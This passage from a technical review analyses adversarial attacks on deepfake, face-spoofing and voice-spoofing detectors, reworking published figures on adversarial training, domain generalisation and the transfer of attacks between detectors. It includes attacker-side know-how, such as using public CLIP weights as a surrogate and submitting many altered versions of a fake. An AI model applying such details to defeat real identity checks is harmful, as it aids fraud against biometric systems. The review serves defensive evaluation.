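Adversarial training did little harm to performance on clean images. The AUC on FaceForensics++ was 0.954 for the ordinary detectors and between 0.943 and 0.955 for the hardened ones. On clean Celeb-DF images, it rose from 0.798 to between 0.817 and 0.829. The hardened detectors became slightly better at detecting unaltered fakes of an unfamiliar kind, while most became worse at detecting altered ones. These detectors probably lost less than the voice detectors did because a large share of their training images was clean. However,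 AUC would not change if all the scores shifted together.

Serrano and colleagues count every attacked image that a detector misclassifies as a successful attack, including images it would have misclassified without the attack. The detectors already made many mistakes on clean Celeb-DF images, with an AUC of about 0.8, so part of the 53% attack success rate on that dataset is ordinary error.

### Working out a mitigation rate

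To summarise the benefit of training, the paper also uses an attack mitigation rate:

mitigation rate = (success rate before − success rate after) / success rate before

The paper reports that, after training on the multi-step attack, the attack success rate fell from 99.6% to 20.2% with the same architecture and familiar faces. The mitigation rate, the share of previously successful attacks that no longer work, is therefore (99.6 − 20.2) / 99.6, or about 80%.

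However, the two success rates measure different things. The 99.6% is the undefended rate for the multi-step attack alone, while the 20.2% averages all three attacks. Starting from the matching average of 85.7% gives a mitigation rate of 76.4%. That difference is minor, but the same mismatch reverses the sign of some results on Celeb-DF:

- After training on the multi-step attack, the average success rate with the same architecture rose from 53.0% to 58.4%, which is a mitigation rate of −10.2%. The paper reports +10.3%, because it starts from 65.1%, the undefended rate for the multi-step attack.
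- After training on the pixel-and-frequency attack, the average fell from 53.0% to 47.5%, which is a mitigation rate of +10.4%. The paper reports −4.4%, because it starts from 45.5%, the undefended rate for that attack.

A few of the mitigation rates for combined strategies do not match the printed averages on either basis, so the attack success rates are more reliable. For example, training on all three attacks raised the attack success rate for a different architecture on Celeb-DF from 55.8% to 60.8%, a mitigation rate of −9.0%, but the paper gives −0.04%.

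### Attacks made for undefended detectors

The study's most important limit is that the researchers computed all the test attacks on the five undefended detectors. Even the paper's "white-box" case therefore measures only how well those attacks transfer to the hardened detectors, none of which faced an adaptive attack. The researchers also appear to have computed the training examples once, on the undefended detectors, whereas the method of Mądry and colleagues generates new examples as the detector learns. If so, the training and test examples came from the same attacks on the same models, which makes a figure like 1.1% much easier to reach.

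The good results still apply to realistic cases, such as attackers who practise on a leaked old version of a company's detector or on a public one. They suggest that retraining works well against such attackers if the company has anticipated their methods and the fakes are of a familiar kind. Gradient masking cannot explain this success, because nobody used the retrained detectors to search for changes that would fool them.

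This limit does not weaken the poor results in the same way, because an adaptive attacker would do at least as well. The 59.1% attack success rate on Celeb-DF is therefore a lower bound for those fakes.

Results for the same architecture and familiar faces show how much the protection depends on having anticipated the attack. The figures below are averages over the five detectors. In the last row, each column shows a test in which the researchers trained on two attacks and held out the third.

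| Adversarial examples in training | Success of single-step attack | Success of multi-step attack | Success of pixel-and-frequency attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.7% | 99.6% | 85.8% |
| Single-step attack | 0.4% | 50.6% | 43.4% |
| Multi-step attack | 31.1% | 0.1% | 29.5% |
| Pixel-and-frequency attack | 32.1% | 52.3% | 1.4% |
| All three attacks | 1.6% | 0.1% | 1.8% |
| The two attacks not used in the test | 29.7% | 29.7% | 35.7% |

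Detectors almost always withstood an attack they had trained on, but an attack that was new to them succeeded about 30% to 50% of the time. Training on two attacks instead of one clearly helped against only one held-out attack, the multi-step one. The pixel-and-frequency attack succeeded more often after training on both of the other attacks (35.7%) than after training on the multi-step attack alone (29.5%).

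When the attacker's architecture differed, held-out attacks on familiar faces succeeded 39% to 40% of the time, well below the undefended rates. On Celeb-DF, adversarial training made the detectors more vulnerable to every held-out attack, with success rates 3.0 to 18.6 percentage points higher than against the undefended detectors. The largest increase, from 45.5% to 64.1%, was for the pixel-and-frequency attack with the same architecture.

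Serrano and colleagues cite the detectors' consistently high clean AUC as evidence that catastrophic overfitting did not occur, but the failed network of Wong and colleagues showed that clean performance is a poor test for it. The detectors trained on the single-step attack resisted that attack almost perfectly but resisted the multi-step attack only half the time, which is a reason to look for catastrophic overfitting. Confirming it would require a multi-step attack on the hardened detectors themselves.

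Training on adversarial examples may not be the only way to make such detectors more robust. *On Improving Robustness of Deepfake Image Detectors* (2026) tested seven recent detectors, which lost much of their performance under attack, and made them more robust without adversarial training. It used varied, high-quality training images and features that depend less on what an image shows. The paper claims this improvement only against known attacks, so its detectors may also be vulnerable to adaptive ones.

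### Training for unfamiliar forgeries

Some researchers instead use an adversary to help a detector recognise forgeries made by methods missing from its training data. *Deepfake Forensics via An Adversarial Game* (Wang, Guo and Zuo, 2021) is based on the observation that manipulated faces often contain fine artefacts that are easy to detect but specific to one forgery method. Its adversary blurs each part of a training image by the amount that most increases the detector's error, so the detector has to find other evidence. In one version, two networks set the blur, one for genuine images and one for fakes. The fullest version adds the small pixel changes of standard adversarial training.

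Researchers trained a detector on one of the four forgery types in FaceForensics++ and tested it on that type and five other sets of fakes. The full method raised the average AUC from 0.698 to 0.766, but this average includes the familiar type, on which the ordinary detector already scored 0.988. On the five unfamiliar sets, the average rose from 0.641 to 0.723. On one of these, made with a face-swapping method, the AUC rose from 0.436 to 0.501, which is no better than guessing.

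Standard adversarial training gave an average of 0.729 across all six sets, so the blurring brought a further gain. Random noise, blur and compression together gave only 0.701. The adversary therefore seems to matter for unfamiliar forgery methods, but much less for unfamiliar image quality. When a detector trained on uncompressed videos faced moderately compressed ones, random compression in training raised its AUC from 0.664 to 0.951, and the version with two networks reached 0.959. Wang and colleagues did not attack their face detectors, so these gains are evidence about unfamiliar forgeries, not adversarial examples.

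Chen and colleagues, whose generator chooses which part of a fake to blend into a genuine face, measured how much their adversary contributed. They trained on each forgery type in turn, tested on three other datasets and averaged the results:

| Training | Average AUC on unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.669 |
| Forgeries chosen by the adversary | 0.709 |
| Forgeries chosen at random, plus the extra tasks of identifying the altered region and the blending | 0.716 |
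| Forgeries chosen by the adversary, plus the extra tasks | 0.769 |

Random choices and the extra tasks accounted for nearly half of the gain, and making the choices adversarial accounted for the rest. The full method did poorly on heavily compressed fakes. A detector trained on one type of forgery had AUCs of 0.628 and 0.568 on two other types, although most of the rival detectors tested were even closer to chance.

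The size of these gains also depends on the ordinary detector used for comparison. The studies here that trained Xception, a widely used image network, on FaceForensics++ and tested it on Celeb-DF got different results. Wang and colleagues report an AUC of 0.551 without adversarial learning, and Chen and colleagues list 0.653. *Improving Deepfake Detection with Reinforcement Learning-Based Adaptive Data Augmentation* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.737 and 0.779 for the same network on two versions of Celeb-DF. Differences in compression and scoring methods probably account for some of this spread, but it is wider than the gains of 0.14 to 0.17 that the first two studies report on Celeb-DF. A well-trained ordinary detector might have left less room for improvement.

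Zhou and colleagues built a successor to the method of Chen and colleagues but did not include the earlier method in their results table. A separate network chooses among seven ways of making synthetic forgeries. It is rewarded when the detector learns steadily, when the detector improves on validation data, and when a forgery fools the detector. The emphasis among these rewards shifts during training, and only the third is adversarial.

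After training on FaceForensics++, the detector averaged an AUC of 0.850 on five unfamiliar datasets, compared with 0.782 for the same network without synthetic forgeries. The best earlier method in the comparison, which uses a fixed recipe for its forgeries, averaged 0.831, so choosing forgeries dynamically added about 0.02. On familiar data, the detector did worse than the ordinary network (0.937 against 0.957). With ResNet-50 as the base network, it averaged 0.791, below the fixed recipe's 0.809. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to ResNet-50 extracting features less well, and acknowledge that their method needs more computation.

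Training can also focus on hard cases without an adversary that creates forgeries. *Tutor-Student Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a "tutor" that gives more weight to existing samples that are difficult for the detector and less to easy ones.

Some of the strongest recent detectors rely on pretraining instead of adversarial training. In *Deepfake Detection that Generalizes Across Benchmarks*, Yermakov, Cech and colleagues (2025) took a large pretrained image model and adjusted only 0.03% of its parameters. They found that training on real and fake versions of the same video was essential, because it stops the detector from relying on irrelevant differences between videos. *The Alpha Blending Hypothesis* (2026) lists their detector, GenD, among four with the highest scores on unfamiliar datasets. These results show that a detector can perform well without an adversary, though developers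 could still add one to a pretrained detector.

Celeb-DF is no longer a demanding test. *Celeb-DF++* (2025) introduces a larger version with more forgery methods and reports that 24 detectors trained on FaceForensics++ all did worse on the new version. Their average AUC fell by about 5% for single frames and 7% for whole videos.

### Adversarial changes to physical fakes

The studies above tested images and videos as files, but a face login also has to deal with printed photos, screens and masks in front of the camera, which an attacker can combine with adversarial changes. *AdvFAS* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2023) first ran five white-box attacks on three existing detectors of presentation attacks, using two datasets. The attack success rate was at least 71.8% in every test and 100% in many.

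AdvFAS, their defence, adds a second output, the corrector, to the detector. The detector gives each image a score between 0 (fake) and 1 (genuine), and the corrector gives a number between 0 and 1. The system multiplies the two:

final score = detector's score × correction

The corrector trains on unaltered images and on fakes altered to fool the detector. It learns to leave the detector's score unchanged where the detector is right and to move it towards the true answer where the detector is wrong. The detector's main training loss excludes the altered fakes, which is meant to preserve its accuracy on unaltered images.

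The formula multiplies the score by a number between 0 and 1, so it can never raise the score. The corrector can therefore turn an acceptance into a rejection, but it cannot accept a genuine user whom the detector has rejected. The paper's theoretical argument assumes that the corrector can fix both kinds of error.

The table compares AdvFAS with ordinary and adversarial training for two detectors. The unaltered images come from WMCA, a dataset with several types of presentation attack, and the altered fakes come from a multi-step white-box attack.

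| Detector | Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy on altered fakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DepthNet | Ordinary | 91.1% | 22.2% |
| DepthNet | Adversarial training | 22.3% | 100% |
| DepthNet | AdvFAS | 87.3% | 92.0% |
| PatchNet | Ordinary | 91.6% | 4.5% |
| PatchNet | Adversarial training | 74.2% | 97.5% |
| PatchNet | AdvFAS | 88.1% | 95.2% |

The adversarially trained DepthNet looks like a failed training run rather than the usual trade-off between accuracy and robustness. Many of the adversarially trained detectors in the paper score close to 21% on unaltered WMCA images, and three score exactly 79.27%. These figures add up to about 100%, as they would if a fifth of the images were genuine and each detector gave nearly all the images the same label. A detector at 79% would be rejecting everyone. One at 21% would be accepting almost every unaltered fake while rejecting the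 altered ones, so it would have learned to recognise the adversarial change instead of the fake. On PatchNet, which gives a fairer comparison, AdvFAS was 14 percentage points more accurate than adversarial training on unaltered images and about 2 points less accurate on altered fakes.

Physical tests of AdvFAS gave mixed results. One test used videos of 3D masks wearing printed adversarial glasses. The ordinary detector recognised 20.4% of the resulting images as fakes, and AdvFAS recognised 88.5%. The glasses had been designed for another detector, so this tested whether the attack transferred between detectors. In another test, volunteers wore 3D faces designed to fool a face matcher. The ordinary detector caught 93.2% of these and AdvFAS caught 78.1%, so the defence made the detector worse at catching this kind of fake.

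Unlike Serrano and colleagues, Chen, Yang and colleagues also ran adaptive attacks, in which the attacker knows about the corrector and targets it together with the detector. They report that accuracy, averaged over unaltered images and altered fakes, stayed at 70% or more. If accuracy on unaltered images was about 88%, an average of 70% would mean that in the worst case AdvFAS caught only 52% of the altered fakes, compared with over 90% in the main tests. It still did better than an undefended detector.

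More recent work tends to train one detector on physical fakes, deepfakes and adversarial examples together. Liu, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Unified Face Attack Detection via Hierarchical Prompt Tuning*, argue that separate detectors are more vulnerable to unknown attacks and harder to deploy. Their earlier dataset, UniAttackData, had 2 types of physical attack and 12 digital ones, 6 of them adversarial. Its successor, UniAttackData+, covers 14 physical and 40 digital types in about 679,000 fake videos of 2,875 people. Every person appears in every type of attack, so a detector cannot do well by memorising whose faces are fake.

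*SUEDE* (2025) describes one such joint detector, tested on UniAttackData and on a merged collection of nine older datasets. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (2025) notes that most joint detectors apply the same criterion to every kind of fake and struggle with advanced attacks. A printed photo and a face swap have little in common, so a single boundary that separates both from real faces is hard to find.

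Researchers can use these datasets to check whether protection against one kind of fake weakens protection against another, as happened with the 3D faces in the AdvFAS test. The datasets are less useful for testing defences against adversarial examples, because their altered images are fixed before a detector is trained on them and so cannot include attacks adapted to that detector.

Xu and colleagues doubt that such detectors are enough by themselves. In their tests, leading face detectors struggled with injected adversarial images, deepfakes and genuine footage. They consider detectors that judge single images suitable only for low-value transactions on a trusted, secure device. They recommend that other systems use the device's sensors to actively probe whether a live person is present.

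## Tests of domain-adversarial training on unfamiliar data

A detector can fail on samples from an unfamiliar camera, room or speech generator, even when nobody has altered the samples to fool it. Domain-adversarial training aims to prevent this by using gradient reversal to hide a sample's source from the detector. To test it, researchers train a detector on some datasets and measure its errors on another. These tests show clear gains, but other changes to the detector have often helped more than the adversarial training.

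### What a new dataset changes

In *DINOFAS*, Ibrahim, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) tested a face detector on OULU-NPU, a public set of phone videos of real and fake faces. When they trained it on part of OULU-NPU and tested it on a camera missing from that part, the average of its two error rates was 0.17%. The average rose to 2.92% when the camera, surroundings and attack materials all changed at once, and to 7.77% when they trained the detector on three other datasets instead of OULU-NPU.

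The planned changes within OULU-NPU were therefore easier to handle than a switch to a separately collected dataset. Separate datasets differ in many ways at once. Jia and colleagues list background, resolution, lighting and participants' ethnicity, and note that the differences are largest among the fakes.

Voice detectors have the same problem. Dao and colleagues compared four leading entries to the ASVspoof 5 challenge on other data. One had an EER of 3.30% on the challenge's own test recordings, but 17.33% on recordings from the 2019 challenge and 18.70% on those from 2021. Better fakes cannot explain the increase, because the older recordings come from older speech generators.

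### The standard face test

Most face studies use the same four public datasets: OULU-NPU, CASIA-FASD, Idiap Replay-Attack and MSU-MFSD. Researchers train on three and test on the fourth, repeating until each has been the test set once. They usually report the half total error rate (HTER), the average of the false accept and false reject rates, for each test, along with the mean of the four. Random guessing gives an HTER of 50%. As Jiang and colleagues point out, the only attacks in these datasets are printed photos and screen replays. The test therefore measures how well a detector handles new cameras, rooms and people, but not new types of attack.

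Early work used domain adaptation, which makes the task easier by letting the detector train on unlabelled samples from the new dataset. *Improving Cross-database Face Presentation Attack Detection via Adversarial Domain Adaptation* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2019) applied it to detecting attacks on face recognition. *CPG-PAD* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) lists results for two adversarial methods of this kind, each trained on one labelled dataset and adapted to another. Over the six pairs of datasets for which both have results, ADDA, a general-purpose method from 2017, had a mean HTER of 39.6%, and DR-UDA, a 2020 method for faces, had 17.9%. The paper's own detector averaged 6.6% on the same pairs without using any samples from the new dataset, but it started from a large pretrained model.

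Later work turned to domain generalisation, which uses only the known datasets. Shao, Lan and colleagues (2019) introduced MADDG in *Multi-adversarial Discriminative Deep Domain Generalization for Face Presentation Attack Detection*. *Cross-domain Face Presentation Attack Detection via Multi-domain Disentangled Representation Learning* (2020) describes MADDG as one feature extractor trained against several domain classifiers at once. Jia and colleagues followed with SSDG, which aligns only the bona fide faces and keeps the fakes from different datasets apart. The table gives the HTERs they report.

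| Detector | Tested on MSU-MFSD | Tested on CASIA-FASD | Tested on Replay-Attack | Tested on OULU-NPU | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | 29.3% | 34.9% | 34.5% | 29.6% | 32.1% |
| MADDG | 17.7% | 24.5% | 22.2% | 27.9% | 23.1% |
| SSDG with MADDG's network | 16.7% | 23.1% | 18.2% | 25.2% | 20.8% |
| SSDG with ResNet-18 | 7.4% | 10.4% | 11.7% | 15.6% | 11.3% |

MADDG cut the ordinary network's mean error by 9 points. SSDG cut it by a further 2.3 points with the same network as MADDG, and by another 9.5 points when Jia and colleagues replaced that network with ResNet-18, a common image classifier that needed a twentieth of the computation. Still, the resulting HTER of 11.3% is high for a login. If the false acceptance and false rejection rates were equal, the detector would accept about one fake in nine and turn away about one genuine user in nine.

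Both methods also depend on having several varied datasets to align. When Jia and colleagues trained on only MSU-MFSD and Replay-Attack, SSDG with MADDG's network had an HTER of 31.9% on CASIA-FASD and 36.0% on OULU-NPU. MADDG had 41.0% and 39.4%, which is not much better than guessing.

### How much the adversarial part contributes

SSDG combines an adversarial domain classifier with two non-adversarial parts, a triplet loss that groups the bona fide faces together and normalisation that puts all features on the same scale so that image quality affects them less. Jia and colleagues removed each part in turn, and also built a version that aligned the fakes as well as the bona fide faces. The table shows the mean HTER over the four tests.

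| Version | With MADDG's network | With ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Full SSDG | 20.8% | 11.3% |
| Without the adversarial domain classifier | 25.0% | 13.6% |
| Without the triplet loss | 24.3% | 15.1% |
| Without normalisation | 25.8% | 12.9% |
| With fakes aligned as well | 23.1% | 12.9% |

The adversarial domain classifier reduced the error by 4.2 points with the older network and 2.3 points with ResNet-18. Normalisation reduced it slightly more with the older network, and the triplet loss reduced it more with ResNet-18. A ResNet-18 detector with no adversarial part had an error of 13.6%, far lower than the full method's 20.8% on the older network. Most of the difference between MADDG's 23.1% and SSDG's 11.3% therefore came from the new network rather than the new training method.

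The last row supports Jia and colleagues' argument against aligning the fakes, although the difference is only 1.6 to 2.3 points. *Dual Reweighting Domain Generalization for Face Presentation Attack Detection* (2021) makes a related criticism, that earlier methods harm generalisation by aligning all samples uniformly, regardless of how complex or biased the data are. Its method gives samples and features different weights. The method had a mean HTER of 15.7% in Zhang and colleagues' table, so it did not beat SSDG with ResNet-18.

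### Comparison with pretrained models

Recent face detectors usually start from a large model pretrained on general images, such as CLIP, which learned from pictures paired with text, or DINOv3, which learned from pictures alone. Developers then retrain a small part of the model on real and fake faces. The table combines results from four papers from 2025 and 2026 that compare such detectors with older ones in the standard test: Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025, *Domain Generalization for Face Anti-spoofing via Content-aware Composite Prompt Engineering*); Yusuf, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026, *Context-Predictive Low-Rank Adaptation for Face Presentation Attack Detection*); Ibrahim and colleagues; and Zhang and colleagues. None of these detectors trained on extra face datasets.

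| Detector | Approach | Mean HTER |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, unchanged | Only a new final classifier is trained | 24.6% |
| MADDG (2019) | Adversarial alignment of all faces | 23.1% |
| SSDG with ResNet-18 (2020) | Adversarial alignment of bona fide faces | 11.3% |
| DINOv3, partly retrained | Ordinary training | 10.9% |
| FoundPAD, larger version (2025) | CLIP, partly retrained | 9.7% |
| DINOFAS (2026) | DINOv3, scored by distance from a typical bona fide face | 9.1% |
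| GAC-FAS (2024) | Alignment of training gradients across datasets, without CLIP | 6.5% |
| CLIP, retrained | Ordinary training | 5.4% |
| CP-JEPA (2026) | CLIP, also trained to predict hidden parts of the image | 3.7% |
| CPG-PAD (2026) | CLIP, guided by visual clues such as paper edges | 2.1% |

The best pretrained detectors made a fifth to a third as many errors as SSDG, and a tenth to a sixth as many as MADDG. But pretraining alone does not guarantee fewer errors. DINOv3 did worse than MADDG when used unchanged, and barely beat SSDG when partly retrained. SSDG also had a higher mean AUC than DINOFAS (0.953 against 0.944), because DINOFAS did poorly when tested on Replay-Attack (17.3% HTER).

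Results for similar CLIP detectors also vary. Partly retrained versions with ordinary training have mean HTERs of 10.6% and 9.7% for the two sizes of FoundPAD, and 4.0% for Yusuf and colleagues' baseline. Their full method, CP-JEPA, improved on that baseline by only 0.2 percentage points. Differences in training therefore matter more here than the added technique, just as the choice of network mattered more for SSDG.

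DINOFAS follows the same reasoning as SSDG but has no adversary. It learns one reference point for bona fide faces and scores each new face by its distance from that point. Training still uses fakes, which are pushed away from the reference point and classified by type in a separate branch. The mean HTER was 14.2% with only the loss that pulls bona fide faces in and pushes fakes away, 13.3% to 14.0% with partial combinations of the training goals, and 9.1% with the full set.

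Researchers still use adversarial training of features. Jiang and colleagues describe a method that combines it with CLIP, and Yusuf and colleagues cite a 2026 detector that uses gradient reversal and is designed for several kinds of camera. The comparisons above do not test how much an adversarial domain classifier would add to the best CLIP detectors.

### How unfamiliar the test data really are

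The reported errors may be too low because Zhang and colleagues chose their threshold from the scores on the test set, as earlier papers had done. They acknowledge that this may be optimistic. When they fixed the threshold on separate validation data instead, the mean HTER rose slightly, from 2.08% to 2.28%. The reported errors may also be too low because HTER gives equal weight to accepting fakes and rejecting genuine users. With the threshold set to accept 1% of fakes, their detector rejected 5.0% of genuine users on average and 8.0% on one of the four datasets.

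The other reason is the choice of checkpoint, the saved copy of the detector that researchers keep. Yusuf and colleagues did not train on the new dataset, but they chose the checkpoint using labelled samples from its development portion. A developer whose customers use an unknown camera has no such samples. Alavi's voice study showed how much this choice can matter.

The four datasets are also fairly easy by current standards. When Yusuf and colleagues trained on three of them and tested on CelebA-Spoof, a much larger dataset with varied lighting, surroundings and attack types, the HTER was 10.7%, about three times the detector's mean on the standard test. Zhang and colleagues ran a similar rotation on three datasets with more varied sensors and attacks, and their mean HTER rose from 2.1% on the standard test to 9.9%. On the same two tests, the HTER of Guo and colleagues' detector rose from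 4.0% to 10.9%.

In the hardest of Zhang and colleagues' three tests, the detector had a fairly high AUC of 0.938, but its true positive rate was only 12.2% at a false positive rate of 1%. An operator who needed to avoid turning away many genuine users would find it almost useless on that dataset.

More varied training data reduces error. Adding CelebA-Spoof lowered the mean error on the standard test from 3.7% to 2.4% for CP-JEPA and from 2.1% to 1.2% for CPG-PAD. As a proportion of the remaining error, these reductions are similar to or larger than those from SSDG's adversarial classifier. Synthetic data was a poorer substitute, and DINOFAS had a mean HTER of 21.4% on the four datasets when trained only on a synthetic collection.

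### Attack types missing from training

SiW-Mv2 is a dataset with 14 types of attack, so researchers can train on 13 and test on the one left out. On this test, DINOFAS had a mean HTER of 4.3% and CP-JEPA had 3.4%, but error rates varied widely between attack types. DINOFAS made no errors on paper masks but had an HTER of 19.6% on novelty glasses that cover the eyes. CP-JEPA had an HTER of 12.5% on makeup that disguises the wearer.

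In these tests, the training and test samples came from the same dataset, so only the attack was new. Jiang and colleagues changed both the dataset and the attack, and trained only on real faces. They used CLIP, which can compare an image with a text description, to learn one description of real faces and 12 descriptions of possible fakes. Training pushes the descriptions of fakes away from real faces and from one another, so that they cover different kinds of attack. When trained on the real faces in the WMCA dataset, the detector had an average error of 18.9% across the 14 attack types in SiW-Mv2. When trained on the real faces in SiW-Mv2 and tested on WMCA, it had an average error of 15.2%.

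Training on fakes did not make unfamiliar attacks easier to detect. Jiang and colleagues used a standard method to tune CLIP on real faces and every type of WMCA fake except the one under test, which gave an average error of 30.0% on SiW-Mv2. They attribute this to overfitting to the attacks in the training data. Their own detector, which learned from real faces alone, had errors ranging from 1.5% on mannequins to 40.5% on novelty glasses, so this approach protects very unevenly against unknown attacks. Engelsma and Jain's fingerprint discriminators were similarly uneven across unfamiliar materials.

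Jiang and colleagues report a much lower error, an HTER of 3.8%, on screen replays in the four standard datasets. But that detector had trained on real faces from all four, so the cameras and rooms were familiar. In the two tests on 3D masks where all the test datasets were new, the HTERs were 22.0% and 20.9%.

Manasa, Patwardhan and colleagues (2025), in *Introducing Nylon Face Mask Attacks*, tested five existing detectors on masks of stretchy nylon printed with another person's face. They used a phone to collect 3,760 bona fide images of 100 people and more than 51,000 images of 28 masks. People wore the masks on the face or the back of the head, and the researchers also fitted them to mannequins. Each detector came in four versions, trained on different combinations of three public datasets, none of which contained this attack, and the researchers did not retrain them. The table shows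 the average EER of the four versions.

| Detector | Worn on the face | Worn on the back of the head | Front of a mannequin | Back of a mannequin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CF-PAD | 2.0% | 6.3% | 6.7% | 6.2% |
| DGUA | 3.4% | 4.4% | 4.2% | 3.4% |
| FLIP | 9.1% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 14.9% |
| LMFD | 12.6% | 9.2% | 12.5% | 11.1% |
| GAC-FAS | 17.4% | 28.4% | 20.0% | 20.2% |

The detectors' ranking on the nylon masks bears little relation to their ranking on the four standard datasets. On the standard datasets, FLIP, which is built on CLIP, has a mean HTER of 3.0% with CelebA-Spoof as extra training data, GAC-FAS has 6.5% and CF-PAD has 11.6%. On the nylon masks, CF-PAD averaged 5.3% across the four scenarios, FLIP 11.4% and GAC-FAS 21.5%. A buyer who chose by the standard results would have picked one of the weaker detectors for this attack.

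GAC-FAS's performance also varied widely with the combination of datasets used to train it. Its EER for masks on the back of the head was 28.4%, with a standard deviation of 32.1 points. The test did not include MADDG or SSDG, so it is not direct evidence about adversarial alignment, but it does show that methods designed for new datasets can behave unpredictably on a new attack. Manasa and colleagues filmed everyone indoors with one model of phone, so the results may differ in other conditions.

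### Speaker-invariant voice detectors

Dao and colleagues used gradient reversal to train a spoofed-speech detector to ignore the speaker's identity. They trained on about 180,000 ASVspoof 5 recordings and tested on nine other English-language datasets. Their main measure is the pooled equal error rate (EER), which applies a single threshold to all nine datasets combined. Shifts in scores between datasets raise this error, so the measure suits systems that receive calls under unknown conditions.

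The tests compared versions with and without gradient reversal, and with and without an information bottleneck, which limits how much detail passes through part of the network. The table also gives the simple average of the separate EERs on the nine datasets, and the result on one of them, SONAR.

| Version | Pooled EER | Average of nine EERs | EER on SONAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 13.7% | 11.8% | 24.4% |
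| Bottleneck only | 11.8% | 8.0% | 9.4% |
| Gradient reversal, with speaker labels from the training data | 12.8% | 10.3% | 21.0% |
| Gradient reversal, guided by a separate speaker recogniser | 11.4% | 8.6% | 21.3% |
| Gradient reversal with the recogniser, plus bottleneck | 10.2% | 8.3% | 23.2% |

The comparison between the first and fourth rows gives the clearest evidence that the adversarial part helps. Gradient reversal guided by the recogniser lowered the pooled EER by 2.3 points and improved the result on all nine datasets. Using the speaker labels in the spoofing data helped much less. Dao and colleagues suggest that 400 training speakers are too few to learn what distinguishes voices in general, whereas the recogniser was trained on over a million recordings of 5,994 speakers.

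The full method has the lowest pooled EER, but the version with a bottleneck and no adversary has a slightly lower simple average. Without SONAR, the full method has the best average too. On SONAR, the bottleneck alone reduced the EER to 9.4%, while every version with gradient reversal stayed above 20%. Hiding the speaker may have removed something useful there, a risk Dao and colleagues had warned about. The comparison is not exact, because the full method's bottleneck sits in the branch that predicts the speaker, and the version without an adversary has no such branch.

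The full method also did worse than the plain detector on the DFADD dataset, where the EER rose from 2.1% to 4.1%. Its EER on CodecFake, whose fakes come from neural audio compression, was still 22.1%, so removing speaker cues did not solve the problem of unfamiliar fakes.

Dao and colleagues also compared the full method with the four leading ASVspoof 5 entries. It averaged 4.5% over five datasets, including the challenge's own, against 11.8% for the best of the four. On the challenge's own data, it did worse than all four, with 5.2% against 3.3% to 4.3%. Gradient reversal explains only part of the better average, because the plain detector, with neither gradient reversal nor a bottleneck, already beat all four entries on each of the other four datasets.

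### New datasets and deliberate changes

Better results on a new dataset don't show that a detector can withstand adversarial examples. An attacker searches for the detector's weak points, whereas a new camera changes the image in ways unrelated to them. Aligning bona fide faces from several datasets makes their features similar, but it doesn't limit how far a small change in the pixels can move a fake's features. In the AdvFAS study, detectors that were accurate on unaltered images missed most of the fakes altered to fool them.

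Jia and colleagues, like Dao and colleagues, measured errors only on new datasets, without adversarial changes. DTDA, a detector in Ibrahim and colleagues' comparison, comes closer to combining the two aims because it trains with domain-related perturbations. Jiang and colleagues describe a method of this type that adds noise to training images to make the datasets look more alike. DTDA's mean HTER of 9.7% is lower than SSDG's, but the noise is meant to hide an image's source, and the HTER was measured on unaltered faces.

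Two studies from the previous sections measured detection of both unaltered and altered fakes, though they tested adversarial training rather than domain-adversarial training. On unfamiliar data, the deepfake detectors that Serrano and colleagues trained this way became slightly better at recognising unaltered fakes but more vulnerable to altered ones, while Alavi's worst-case filters had the opposite effect on voice detectors. Because one kind of performance can improve while the other gets worse, a developer has to test both.

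The move to pretrained models makes the missing tests more important. CLIP's weights are public, and the CLIP detectors above either keep most or all of them unchanged or start training from them. An attacker who knows only that a detector uses CLIP can therefore obtain a close approximation of its largest part.

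## Why one attack can work against several detectors

A company can keep its detector's design, parameters and training data secret, but this protects the detector only if adversarial examples made on other detectors fail against it. If they transfer, attackers can practise on their own detector for as long as they like, and the company sees nothing until the finished fake arrives. Results so far differ widely. Attacks made for another architecture usually fooled Serrano and colleagues' undefended deepfake detectors, while the voice detectors of Kawa and colleagues and of Alavi withstood attacks made for other detectors much better than attacks made for them.

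### Sixty detectors attacked in pairs

For *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?*, Mamede, Neto and Sequeira (2026) trained 60 deepfake detectors, one for each combination of six network architectures, two kinds of pretraining and five sets of training fakes. The pretraining used either everyday photographs or a face recognition task. The training fakes were face swaps, faces animated with someone else's expressions, wholly synthetic faces, edited faces, or all four types together.

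Each of the 60 detectors served in turn as the source, the detector on which the attacker computes the changes. The attacker knew everything about the source and nothing about the targets, which were the other 59 detectors. The researchers altered the same 2,000 fakes against every source, using two attacks (A and B below), and tested the results on every target. An attack may carry over from one detector to another but not in reverse, so each direction counts separately, which gives 60 × 59 = 3,540 ordered pairs per attack. The attack success rate covers only fakes that the target caught before they were altered, so ordinary misses do not inflate it.

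| How the researchers counted success | Attack A | Attack B | Either attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against the source itself | 99.78% | 99.96% | – |
| Average over all other detectors as sources | 7.21% | 19.52% | – |
| Best result over a restricted pool of sources | 29.71% | 62.59% | 64.48% |
| Best result over all other detectors as sources | 91.90% | 90.01% | 96.37% |

Both attacks almost always fooled the source detector, so the low averages do not come from weak attacks. The restricted pool leaves out every source that has the target's architecture or was trained on all of the target's training fakes, so it represents an attacker who can copy neither.

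### Why 64.48% is an upper bound

The gap between 19.52% and 64.48% comes mostly from how the researchers counted successes. They tested every altered version of a fake on the target and counted a success if at least one got through. For a target trained on one type of fake, the restricted pool contains 30 sources, one for each combination of five other architectures, two kinds of pretraining and three other types of fake. With two attacks, that makes 60 altered versions of each fake, or 80 for a target trained on all four types.

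Small chances add up when an attack counts as successful if any version passes. If each of 60 versions had an independent 2% chance of passing, at least one would pass about 70% of the time. Real versions are not independent, but trying more of them still generally raises the chance that one passes.

An attacker who can submit only one version has to choose it without knowing which will work. To reach 64.48%, they would need the target's results, or enough tries to submit dozens of versions of the same fake. A login that enforces NIST's limit on consecutive failures would stop most such searches, but a service that checks any number of uploaded files would not.

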